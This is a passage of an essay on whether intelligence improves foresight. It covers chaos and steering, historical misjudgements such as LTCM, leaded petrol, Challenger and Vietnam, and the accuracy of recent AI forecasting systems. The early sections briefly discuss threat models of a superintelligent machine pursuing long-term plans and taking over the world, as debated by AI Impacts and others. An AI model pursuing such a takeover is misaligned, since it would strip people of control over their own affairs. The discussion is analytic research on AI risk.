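These scores are weak evidence for their conclusion. In the Swedish study by Adams and colleagues, the median chief executive of a large company scored about as well as doctors do, so even the ranking of occupations is uncertain. AI Impacts points out that companies may accept somewhat less intelligence in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that intelligence correlates at 0.3 with how well people would run a company, which is about the recent estimate for job performance in general, and that companies pick the best 0.1% of potential leaders. Those leaders would be about 3.4 standard deviations above average in leadership, but only 0.3 × 3.4 ≈ 1.0 above average in intelligence, which is close to the Swedish executives' scores. The scores are therefore compatible with intelligence helping leaders about as much as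 it helps other workers.

The scores also come only from people. Even if a chief executive with an IQ of 140 does no better than one with an IQ of 120, a machine much more capable than either might still find useful patterns that both would miss. People plan much better than chimpanzees, who live under the same unpredictable weather, because people found regularities that chimpanzees didn't, such as the seasons on which farming depends. Barak and Edelman could reply that a company's future is too chaotic for such patterns to exist, but the same reasoning would seem to show that people can't plan better than chimpanzees. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed.

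How useful more intelligence would be therefore depends largely on how many regularities people have yet to discover, and we can't work that out from chaos theory. The AI weather models found some in records that meteorologists had held for years, while the 160 models of family life found very few in the data they used.

Barak and Edelman also think that a machine with long-term plans of its own would face people with powerful AI tools for engineering, security and analysis, rather than the unaided people critics imagine. If long-range planning adds little, those people should be able to compete with the machine. AI Impacts doubts this, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and because intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. It thinks the argument shows that the gap in skill would be smaller than we might expect, but not that it would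 be close to zero.

### Steering instead of predicting

An agent that can't predict a chaotic system may be able to avoid it. Heninger noticed that professional pinball players hardly ever let the ball bounce among the disks. They catch it on a flipper, hold it still, and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They score far more than beginners without being any better at predicting the ball's path among the disks. Heninger treats this as a consequence of the limit on prediction, since players have to give up on part of the table, while his critics think it shows why the limit matters so little. A good plan doesn't contain steps that depend on unpredictable events, so being unable to predict them may do the planner little harm.

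Sometimes an agent can make the system itself less chaotic. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. City planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly partly because smooth traffic is easier to predict. These interventions reduce λ in the horizon formula, which lengthens the horizon much more than better measurement does. Halving λ doubles the horizon, while measuring the ball on Heninger's table twice as precisely adds less than half a bounce.

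An agent can also correct errors as they arise. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, when she would correct it again. She could keep the ball among the disks for as long as she liked, with measurements about a million times coarser than the width of an atom. People balance a broom on one hand in the same way, by reacting quickly when it starts to fall rather than predicting where it will be in a minute.

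An agent can control a chaotic system only while it can keep measuring and adjusting it. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather somewhat, for instance by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require changing what they do every day as new errors grow. A pinball player who looked away for 12 bounces would be no better off than one who had never touched the ball. Constant correction also requires enough power to push the system back. If other people are pushing it in different directions, quick reactions may matter more than a good model.

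Finally, like the trader who sees prices five seconds further ahead, an agent in a contest needs only to predict better than its rivals. If each bounce multiplies the error by five, a pinball player with a camera 25 times as accurate as her opponent's can see two bounces further. That is a small gain from a large improvement, but if the two players bet on where the ball will go, she will win the bets about those two bounces. Chaos can also make rivals more equal. If both players' instruments were already close to the atomic limit, neither player could gain more than a fraction of a bounce, no matter how intelligent she was. And if her opponent buys the same camera, she loses her advantage, although both players now see further.

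Heninger, Barak and Edelman are right that no amount of intelligence could make a plan reliable if it depends on a long and exact chain of chaotic events. AI Impacts gives the example of a story in which a superintelligent machine says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in her next conversation, setting off events that end with the machine taking over the world. Nobody could plan such a sequence. But this doesn't put a low limit on what an intelligent agent can achieve, because such an agent would choose a different plan. A more intelligent agent may also be better at recognising which parts of the world are predictable, which is useful foresight even if it forecasts the other parts no better than anyone else.

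The more easily an agent can change course, the more it can rely on steering instead of prediction. The town can put up its temporary barriers whenever the gauge indicates that a flood is coming and remove them a week later, so it needs to predict only a few days ahead. Once it has built a dam and people have settled below it, changing course could mean moving hundreds of families. The council therefore has to rely on a 50-year forecast when it chooses the dam, and a more intelligent council might prefer the barriers for that reason alone.

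## Why have brilliant people and able organisations misjudged the results of their decisions?

Few famous misjudgements came from the limits that chaos puts on prediction. Somebody foresaw the danger and warned the people in charge before American companies put lead in petrol, before the United States sent an army to Vietnam, and before the space shuttle *Challenger* took off on a freezing morning. The people in charge were able enough to understand the warnings, but they had strong reasons to discount them. A lack of foresight explains more of what went wrong at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and nearly all of the harm done by CFCs, the refrigerator gases that damaged the ozone layer.

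In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton proposed five general reasons why actions have results that nobody expected. The simplest is ignorance. A council may not know that its valley floor leaks, and may not have time to find out before the next flood. People also make errors, and Merton thought a common one was to assume that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so badly that they don't ask what else will follow, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or they may act on basic values without considering consequences at all. His example was the Protestants whose duty to work hard and live simply made them rich, which made it harder for them to live simply. Finally, making a prediction public can make it less likely to come true, as when Marx's prediction that workers would get steadily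 poorer helped to inspire trade unions.

Intelligence should help with ignorance and error, but it may do little about immediate interests and basic values, because these determine which consequences people bother to look for. For example, a highly intelligent council that is desperate to stop next spring's flood may be as impatient to start building as a less intelligent one.

Merton also warned that it is hard to establish afterwards what people intended. He gave the example of a rider thrown from his horse who claims he was "simply dismounting". The best evidence about a misjudgement is therefore what people wrote before they knew the outcome.

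### Long-Term Capital Management

Merton's son, the economist Robert C. Merton, was a partner in Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a fund that began trading in 1994 under the celebrated bond trader John Meriwether. Another partner was Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics with the younger Merton. Investors earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. In August 1998 alone, LTCM lost 44% of its capital, and by late September it was close to default.

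Most of LTCM's trades were bets that two prices would converge. MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, a chapter of a 2006 book on financial models, gives the example of Royal Dutch and Shell. The two companies split the income of a single oil business 60 to 40, so their shares should have traded at a fixed ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch cost about 8% more than that ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell shares and sold borrowed Royal Dutch shares. For every $100 of Shell it held, it would gain about $8 when the gap closed, whatever happened to oil prices or the stock market. If the gap widened to 17%, it would lose about $9, at least until the gap narrowed again.

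Gains like these are small compared with the sums involved, so LTCM borrowed heavily. According to the official American report, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), the fund held over $125 billion in assets at the end of August 1998, more than 25 times its capital at the start of the year. At 25 to 1, a 1% fall in the assets' value costs a quarter of the capital, and a 4% fall wipes it out. MacKenzie points out that the five largest investment banks had borrowed in about the same proportion. But LTCM lacked the income from other businesses that banks can use to cover a bad month.

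The partners relied on diversification. Their bets ranged from American mortgages to Italian bonds, and in five years of data the results of different bets were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.1 or less. To be careful, they also ran their calculations with correlations of about 0.3. In the crisis, the correlations rose to about 0.7.

We can estimate how much this mattered. If a fund spreads its money equally over n positions, each with a standard deviation of s, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, then the standard deviation of the whole fund is

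s√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

LTCM had 13 major positions. If they were equal in size and the return on each had a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio's return would be 0.41s at a correlation of 0.1, 0.59s at 0.3 and 0.85s at 0.7. The jump in correlations from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore made the fund only about 1.4 times as risky as the cautious calculation implied. LTCM's risk model estimated the standard deviation of the fund's returns at 14.5% a year, or about 4% a month. Even at 1.4 times that, a loss of 44% in one month is more than seven standard deviations, which would practically never happen if returns followed a bell curve. The rise in correlations therefore can't explain the loss by itself, and each price must also have moved much further than the partners thought likely.

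The trigger was Russia's default on its debt on 17 August, which sent investors everywhere rushing into safe assets. MacKenzie argues that LTCM's success had made it vulnerable, because other banks and funds had copied its trades and together held much the same portfolio. When losses forced some of them to sell, prices moved against the rest, who then had to sell too. Otherwise unrelated assets, such as Italian bonds and Royal Dutch shares, were connected because the same investors owned them.

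MacKenzie tests this by comparing markets where LTCM and its imitators had positions with similar markets where they had none. LTCM had sold options on the main American and European stock indices, which would lose money if investors came to expect bigger swings in share prices. Between early summer and September, the swings implied by option prices rose by 7 to 9.5 percentage points in those markets, but by only 4.7 in Japan, where LTCM had sold no such options. A general rush to safety doesn't obviously explain the difference. Investors rushed to safety again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but far less money was in such trades by then, and LTCM's successor fund came through unharmed. But MacKenzie's price data came from that successor fund, and much of his account rests on interviews with LTCM's partners, who had reason to prefer an explanation that cleared them of recklessness.

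Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, blames the partners more directly, arguing that they severely underestimated their risk because they relied on a short history and had concentrated their bets. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since the partners could not have learned from years when LTCM had few imitators what would happen once it had many.

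The final losses came from a kind of bank run. On 2 September, Meriwether wrote to investors about August's losses and invited them to put in more money. The letter was on the internet within minutes. Banks that had traded with LTCM expected it to fail, so they valued their contracts with it at prices as unfavourable to the fund as they could justify, because this let them demand more collateral. This cost the fund about $1 billion on its stock index options alone. In 1948, the elder Merton had used a bank run as his main example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people believe it. Fourteen firms eventually put in $3.6 billion and took over 90% of the fund.

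The partners at Long-Term Capital Management had some clues to the danger. One of them told MacKenzie that good opportunities had been getting much scarcer, as would happen if other firms were copying the fund's trades. A more intelligent strategist might have inferred that many others now held the same bets and asked what would happen if they all sold at once. But no one could see the rivals' positions, so even that strategist would have had to guess how large the danger was.

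Keeping more capital would have made the fund safer without requiring any such insight. At the end of 1997, the partners gave $2.7 billion back to investors without reducing the fund's positions. If they had kept it, the same losses would have left the fund with about $3 billion, and the run might never have started. But they had an incentive to give it back, because less capital meant a higher return on each dollar. Outsiders could have insisted on more caution, but the President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that lenders and investors had asked few questions, partly because of the partners' reputations. The partners' intelligence therefore also did harm, by persuading other people not to check their decisions.

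### Lead and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, who led fuel research at General Motors, produced two inventions that did enormous harm. In 1921, his team found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, the rattle that occurs when fuel ignites at the wrong moment.

Lead was already a well-known poison. Kovarik (2005) recounts in *ETHYL* that scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT warned Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, about the additive. A chemist who had worked on it for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might endanger the public, Midgley replied that the company had considered this very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". The fuel, which he expected to earn about $36 million a year, went on sale in 1923.

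In October 1924, workers making the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery began to snatch at insects that weren't there. Five of them died within a week. Midgley poured the liquid over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the men for ignoring instructions. The following April, he told a meeting of chemists that no other known material could reduce engine knocking, although three years earlier he had written that alcohol and benzene also did so. Kovarik has a thesis to defend about these alternatives, but the internal memos he quotes leave little doubt that Midgley knew about them. It is less certain that any of them was as cheap, since a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon of fuel, while alcohol had to make up 10 to 20% of it.

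*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from April 1925 in which the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning from leaded petrol would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Nobody could have said then exactly how much harm small doses would do over a lifetime. In 1926 a committee of medical experts found no good grounds for a ban, relying partly on a test by the manufacturer in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. The committee also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and asked for the research to continue. For the next 40 years, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, the manufacturer's medical director.

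A 2022 systematic review, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, links leaded petrol to millions of early deaths and to lower IQs in children. Merton would have attributed part of this to ignorance, but the ignorance lasted because the people who could have ended it had an immediate interest in selling the fuel. Midgley was intelligent enough to design the missing experiments. Greed may not have been the only motive. Howard (2011), in *The Polluters*, a review of a history of industrial pollution, describes highly intelligent and often well-meaning scientists who thought they knew best how to manage pollution.

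Midgley's other invention, CFCs, went wrong for a different reason. In the late 1920s, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which were dangerous when they leaked. In his radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime*, Kettering recalled that a replacement must not burn, poison people or irritate them, and should be cheap. CFCs met all these requirements. At a public demonstration in 1930, Midgley inhaled some and used his breath to blow out a candle. His earlier demonstration with tetraethyl lead had been misleading, but this one was fair because a lungful of the gas was harmless.

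CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974. In 1928 there was no good theory of how the ozone layer formed. A cleverer Midgley might have wondered where such a stable gas would end up, but he would have had no way to find out.

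Later scientists did have the means to predict the damage from CFCs, and they did so in time to prevent most of it. According to Invention & Technology, researchers calculated that losing even 5% of the ozone would cause 40,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. The country stopped using CFCs as spray propellants in 1978, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which led to a phase-out. CFCs are therefore an example of both failed and successful foresight, although the successful foresight came almost 50 years after the invention and from different people.

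### Vietnam

The presidents who took the United States to war in Vietnam had advisers with unusually impressive credentials. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had taught at Harvard Business School and run the Ford Motor Company. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had become a Harvard dean at 34. The journalist David Halberstam gave his 1972 book about them the ironic title *The Best and the Brightest*.

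The Kennedy and Johnson administrations had warnings about the war in Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, recalled telling President Kennedy in 1961 that sending troops would put 300,000 Americans in Vietnam within five years, and Kennedy replying that he was crazy. By the end of 1966, about 385,000 were there. In war games that the Pentagon ran in 1964, bombing failed to break North Vietnam's will. In July 1965, Ball warned President Johnson in writing that once the United States had suffered heavy casualties, its involvement would be almost impossible to reverse, but Johnson sent more troops that month.

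Leslie Gelb, who directed the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, and Richard Betts argue in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that most of the leaders knew their chances were poor. On this view, each president did what seemed necessary to avoid losing while he was in office, and hoped for the best. A March 1965 memo by McNamara's aide John McNaughton supports this. He attributed 70% of America's purpose to avoiding a humiliating defeat and only 10% to giving the South Vietnamese a better life. Given those aims, even a bloody stalemate might be better than withdrawal. The historian Fredrik Logevall, in *Choosing War* (1999), agrees that Johnson could have withdrawn and that his officials were often gloomy about the prospects, but thinks he stayed in to protect his own credibility and his party's.

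McNamara gave ignorance a larger role. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), he wrote that he and his colleagues knew very little about Vietnam's history and politics, and had few experts to consult because a purge in the 1950s had driven out many of the government's specialists on Asia. Like Merton's thrown rider, he may have been protecting his pride, since it is less painful to admit to ignorance than to having seen the danger and gone ahead. Still, the ignorance was real, and some officials seriously underestimated how many losses North Vietnam would accept.

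We should also be careful about praising those who gave warnings. A government has so many advisers that, whatever happens, one of them will probably have predicted it. Some of the warnings Johnson received were wrong, such as the claim that most of Southeast Asia would turn communist if South Vietnam fell. He had to decide whom to believe without knowing the outcome, and higher intelligence might have helped him do that. But if Gelb, Betts and Logevall are right, a more accurate forecast of the war would have changed little, because he was trying above all not to be the president who lost it.

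### The *Challenger* launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next day. They feared that the rubber rings in the boosters' joints would be too stiff to seal properly in the cold. They wanted to wait until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA's managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, one of them told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat", and the company withdrew its objection. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

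The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, found that the engineers had a better case than they had presented. In the debate, both sides had looked only at earlier flights on which hot gas had damaged the rings. Damage had occurred at 75°F as well as at 53°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that the rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

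In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the same records to estimate that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of ending in disaster because of the O-rings. On that estimate, *Challenger* might well have returned safely. The decision to launch would still have been terrible, because waiting for a warmer day would have reduced the risk to about 2%.

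More intelligence could have helped here, since anyone who thought to ask about the undamaged flights could have found the pattern in minutes. People make a similar mistake in the four-card task when they don't turn over the 7. But the engineers had reached the right conclusion without the full chart. They failed because their managers expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection, so greater intelligence would not have helped them.

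In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA slowly came to regard damaged O-rings as normal because every shuttle that had them came home. She rejects the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Merton had already described NASA's error, the assumption that what worked before will work again. Experience normally corrects mistaken forecasts, but here it strengthened one, because 24 flights can easily pass without an accident even if each carries a 2% risk.

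### Groups of clever people

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that failures like Vietnam can happen when members of a close-knit group care so much about agreeing that they stop examining alternatives. They keep their doubts to themselves, and each takes the others' silence for agreement. But Roderick Kramer re-examined the Vietnam decisions 25 years later, using newly available records, and concluded that political calculation had mattered more than Janis thought. Groupthink also fits *Challenger* poorly, because Thiokol's engineers argued openly until their managers overruled them.

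Meredith Belbin, a British management researcher, ran a business game for managers on a course at Henley. He put those with the highest scores on tests of mental ability into the same team, which he called an Apollo team. He reported in *Management Teams* (1981) that the members of these teams tended to argue at length and found it hard to agree on a plan. Only three of the 25 Apollo teams won, and the most common finishing position for Apollo teams was sixth out of eight.

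These results don't prove that brilliant teams do worse than ordinary ones, though writers often cite them as proof. A team with no advantage would win one contest in eight, or about three in 25, which is how many the Apollo teams won. The six sixth places are no more surprising, because if the Apollo teams had finished in random positions, there would have been a better than even chance of some position coming up at least six times. The results don't rule out a sizeable advantage either. If high scores had doubled a team's chance of winning, there would still have been about a 10% chance of three wins or fewer.

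Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 192 small groups tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, as individuals do on intelligence tests. But this general group ability had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and worse when a few people did most of the talking.

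The correlation of 0.15 is low partly because random groups differ little in average IQ. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the averages of random groups of four have a standard deviation of only 7.5. Raising everyone's IQ by 15 points would therefore raise a group's average by two standard deviations, and the best straight-line prediction is that the group's ability would rise by 0.3 standard deviations. This is twice what the correlation suggests, but still modest.

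Bates and Gupta (2017) got a very different result in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither taking turns nor having more women made a group more able. The 80% is uncertain because the number of groups was small. But the disagreement is too large to ignore, and it shows how much the answer can depend on the tasks and on how well researchers measure members' intelligence.

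*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Riedl and colleagues, is the largest analysis so far, combining 22 studies of 1,356 groups. It again found that groups have a general ability, and that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. This supports the view that intelligence helps groups but working well together helps more. Woolley and others from the 2010 study were among the researchers, so it isn't a fully independent check. None of these laboratory groups had a manager who could overrule the others or a contract to lose, so we can't learn much from them about how Thiokol's engineers might have prevailed.

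### What famous failures can prove

If the partners of LTCM were highly intelligent and still badly misjudged the risks they were taking, that one case is enough to show that high intelligence doesn't guarantee foresight. Further cases can show how foresight fails or why people ignore it.

However many such cases we collect, we can't learn from them whether intelligent people misjudge the results of their decisions less often than others. For that, we need to know how many decisions each group makes and how many turn out badly. Suppose brilliant people make 800 of the 1,000 largest decisions in some period and fail in 10% of them, while everyone else makes the other 200 and fails in 20%. Brilliant people will then be responsible for 80 of the 120 failures, and so for two-thirds of the famous disasters, even though their failure rate is half that of everyone else. Something like this is likely,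 because governments, banks and laboratories tend to give their largest decisions to people with impressive records.

People also remember surprising failures better. In August 1998, another hedge fund, High-Risk Opportunities, went bankrupt after betting heavily on Russian bonds. MacKenzie spends a chapter on LTCM and about two sentences on this fund, which had no Nobel prizewinners. When Midgley died in 1944, newspapers praised him as a hero of American invention. Decades later, The New York Times published *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History’s Biggest Mistakes* about him. His brilliance is part of what makes the story worth telling. Few people write about the many chemists of ordinary talent whose products also proved harmful, or about clever ones who dropped a dangerous compound after testing it.

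Anyone who judges intelligence by its famous failures makes the same mistake as the managers who looked only at the flights that had gone wrong on the eve of the *Challenger* launch. Researchers have to list the decisions before they know the results, so that they count the successes too. They did this in the Scottish study, where they tested almost every child born in 1936 and then waited to see who lived longest. Nobody has done this for wars, hedge funds or chemical inventions.

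## Have more capable AI systems become better forecasters?

AI systems have become much better forecasters as they have become more capable. As recently as mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the best AI systems. A year later, the best systems were about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. Some of the improvement comes from search tools and averaging several forecasts rather than better underlying models. AI forecasters have done worse on questions about what would happen if someone took a particular action. There is also much less evidence that their forecasts help people make better decisions.

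### How an AI forecaster works

Developers usually build an AI forecaster from a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. They then add a scaffold, software that takes the model through the steps of making a forecast. The simplest bots on Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, have a short scaffold that collects recent news about the question and passes it to the model. Metaculus instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. It also tells the model that the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives a probability.

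More elaborate systems, such as one from the company Cassi AI, first break the question into sub-questions. If the question is whether a government will fall, the sub-questions might be how many seats the coalition holds and when the next budget vote is due. The system searches for answers, filters out old or irrelevant material, and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Some developers also have their bots calculate base rates.

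In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three may have made the same mistake, and nobody can check the forecasts until 2040.

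Averaging several forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel out. The formula for the risk of Long-Term Capital Management's portfolio also shows how much it helps. If the errors of five equally good forecasts correlate at 0.8, as they might when one model answers five times, averaging reduces the typical error by about 8%, compared with about 34% at a correlation of 0.3. Some developers therefore combine models from different companies, hoping the models will make different mistakes.

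Many developers also correct the model's confidence. Suppose events to which a model gives a 90% chance have happened only 80% of the time. Platt scaling, in its simplest form, converts each probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies them by a number fitted to past results, and converts the result back into a probability. Here that number would be about 0.63, which turns 90% into 80% and 70% into 63%. In Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 of its analyses, this correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by a modest 0.016.

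### Keeping the answers out of the test

Past events are an unreliable test of a language model's forecasting, even though asking about thousands of them would be the easiest method. The model may have read about the outcomes in its training data, and models can't reliably ignore that information. A search for old news can also return a misdated article that reveals the outcome.

One research team claimed that its model beat the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 (lower is better). Metaculus reports that the result did not hold up on a different set of questions, and that information about the outcomes could plausibly have leaked to the model. The comparison was also unfair, because the team had corrected the model's confidence but not the crowd's. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

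The safest solution is to ask only about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, does this with its ForecastBench test, releasing 500 questions every two weeks. Half, such as whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent, are based on public statistics. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. But researchers have to wait for the answers, so most of what they know about AI forecasters concerns short-range forecasts.

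### Level with the superforecasters?

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 on the 0-to-1 scale, after adjustment for question difficulty. The older GPT-4 had scored 0.131, and superforecasters 0.081. They extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

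The institute announced probable parity in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test comparing the accuracy of the top system, Cassi's, with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that two equally good forecasters would often differ by this much through luck. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. These figures don't prove parity, because a test with few questions can easily miss a real difference.

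The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and Cassi's system answered different ones later. To adjust for difficulty, ForecastBench compares each forecast on a market question with the market price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recalculated the results. On 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, which was 0.017 better than the market's 0.100. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions. The two leads differ by only 0.005, and each is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.017.

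Forecasters on ForecastBench can also do well on market questions without much skill, because they see a recent market price. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it, and its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994. According to Dominus, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably did better after allowing for the number of tests. On an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the prices and 68.1 with them. Simply repeating the prices would have scored about 70.9. A high score on these questions therefore largely reflects the accuracy of the market prices. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so this doesn't give AI an unfair advantage over them.

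Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that machines have caught up, but the objection is fair. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

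In October, the economist Tim Harford reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that superforecasters scored 68.9 on the overall index, the best AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8 on average. Superforecasters and the best AI systems are both still closer to the score for always saying 50% than to a perfect score of 100.

### The Metaculus contests

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Forecasters earn the most points by being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which probably favours a program that can check the news at any hour. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

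Metaculus runs a stricter comparison called FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't make the team by being lucky on the questions used in the comparison. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The first five results in the table come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the last comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

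| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

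A score of zero means a tie. The scale is logarithmic, so on yes-or-no questions a score of −20 means the bots gave the true outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1 means about 1% less. In summer 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935, so luck could easily explain their lead. Nearly all of the bots' improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026, and they did not steadily catch up during the first four seasons.

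The professionals' narrow lead is compatible with an AI system winning the Cup, because luck largely determines who comes first when many entrants have similar skill, and several strong bots had a chance of winning. ForecastBench compares single AI systems with the median of a group of superforecasters from 2024. All three results would be unsurprising if the best AI systems and the best people were about equally accurate on short-range questions, and none is precise enough to show which group is better.

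Most bots are much worse than the best ones. The combined forecast of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals, because averaging in many weak forecasts did more harm than good. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining the forecasts of a few bots seems to help. In the spring, the top bot scored −4.51 on its own, while combinations of two to ten bots scored around −2, although these differences could be due to chance.

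### Better models or better tools?

Metaculus compares how well AI models forecast by giving them the same instructions and the same kind of news. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, beat GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by about 16 points per question. The best models have improved by about 0.9 points a month. This suggests that forecasting improves with general capability, at least when the gap between models is large.

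Smaller gaps in capability are a less reliable guide to forecasting skill. Among the bots that Metaculus ran with the same basic instructions in spring 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 in its high-effort setting. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 in the same setting, and o3, a much older model, scored 8.5. The confidence intervals overlap, so this ranking may be wrong, but a developer can't assume the latest model is the best forecaster.

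Newer models also have more recent training data, an advantage that has little to do with intelligence. Metaculus cites a test in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their knowledge went out of date. Giving them news articles reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Part of the improvement from one model to the next may therefore come from more recent information.

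Tools matter too. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat plain bots by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimates that this equals about nine months of progress in the models. That's probably too high, because the five were chosen for their high scores, which implies that some of their lead was luck (the optimizer's curse). Search matters even more, because even a very capable model can't work out recent news by reasoning. In a live test of one AI forecaster, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse.

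It is harder to say which features of a scaffold help. In autumn 2025, bots that used more research sources tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* reports that this correlation fell to 0.19 in the spring survey. None of the survey's 33 features, including base rates, sub-questions and averaging, had a statistically significant link with accuracy after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests.

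Even using one of the newest top models correlated with accuracy at only 0.20, about the same as the correlation between intelligence and accuracy in the human tournaments. With 40 bots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.48. The narrow range of models probably weakens this correlation too, since 34 of 39 developers in the autumn survey already used a top model.

The result of the September Cup also suggests that expensive tools aren't essential. The winner, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. One win could be luck, but all the entrants can use similar language models, which may account for most of their bots' accuracy.

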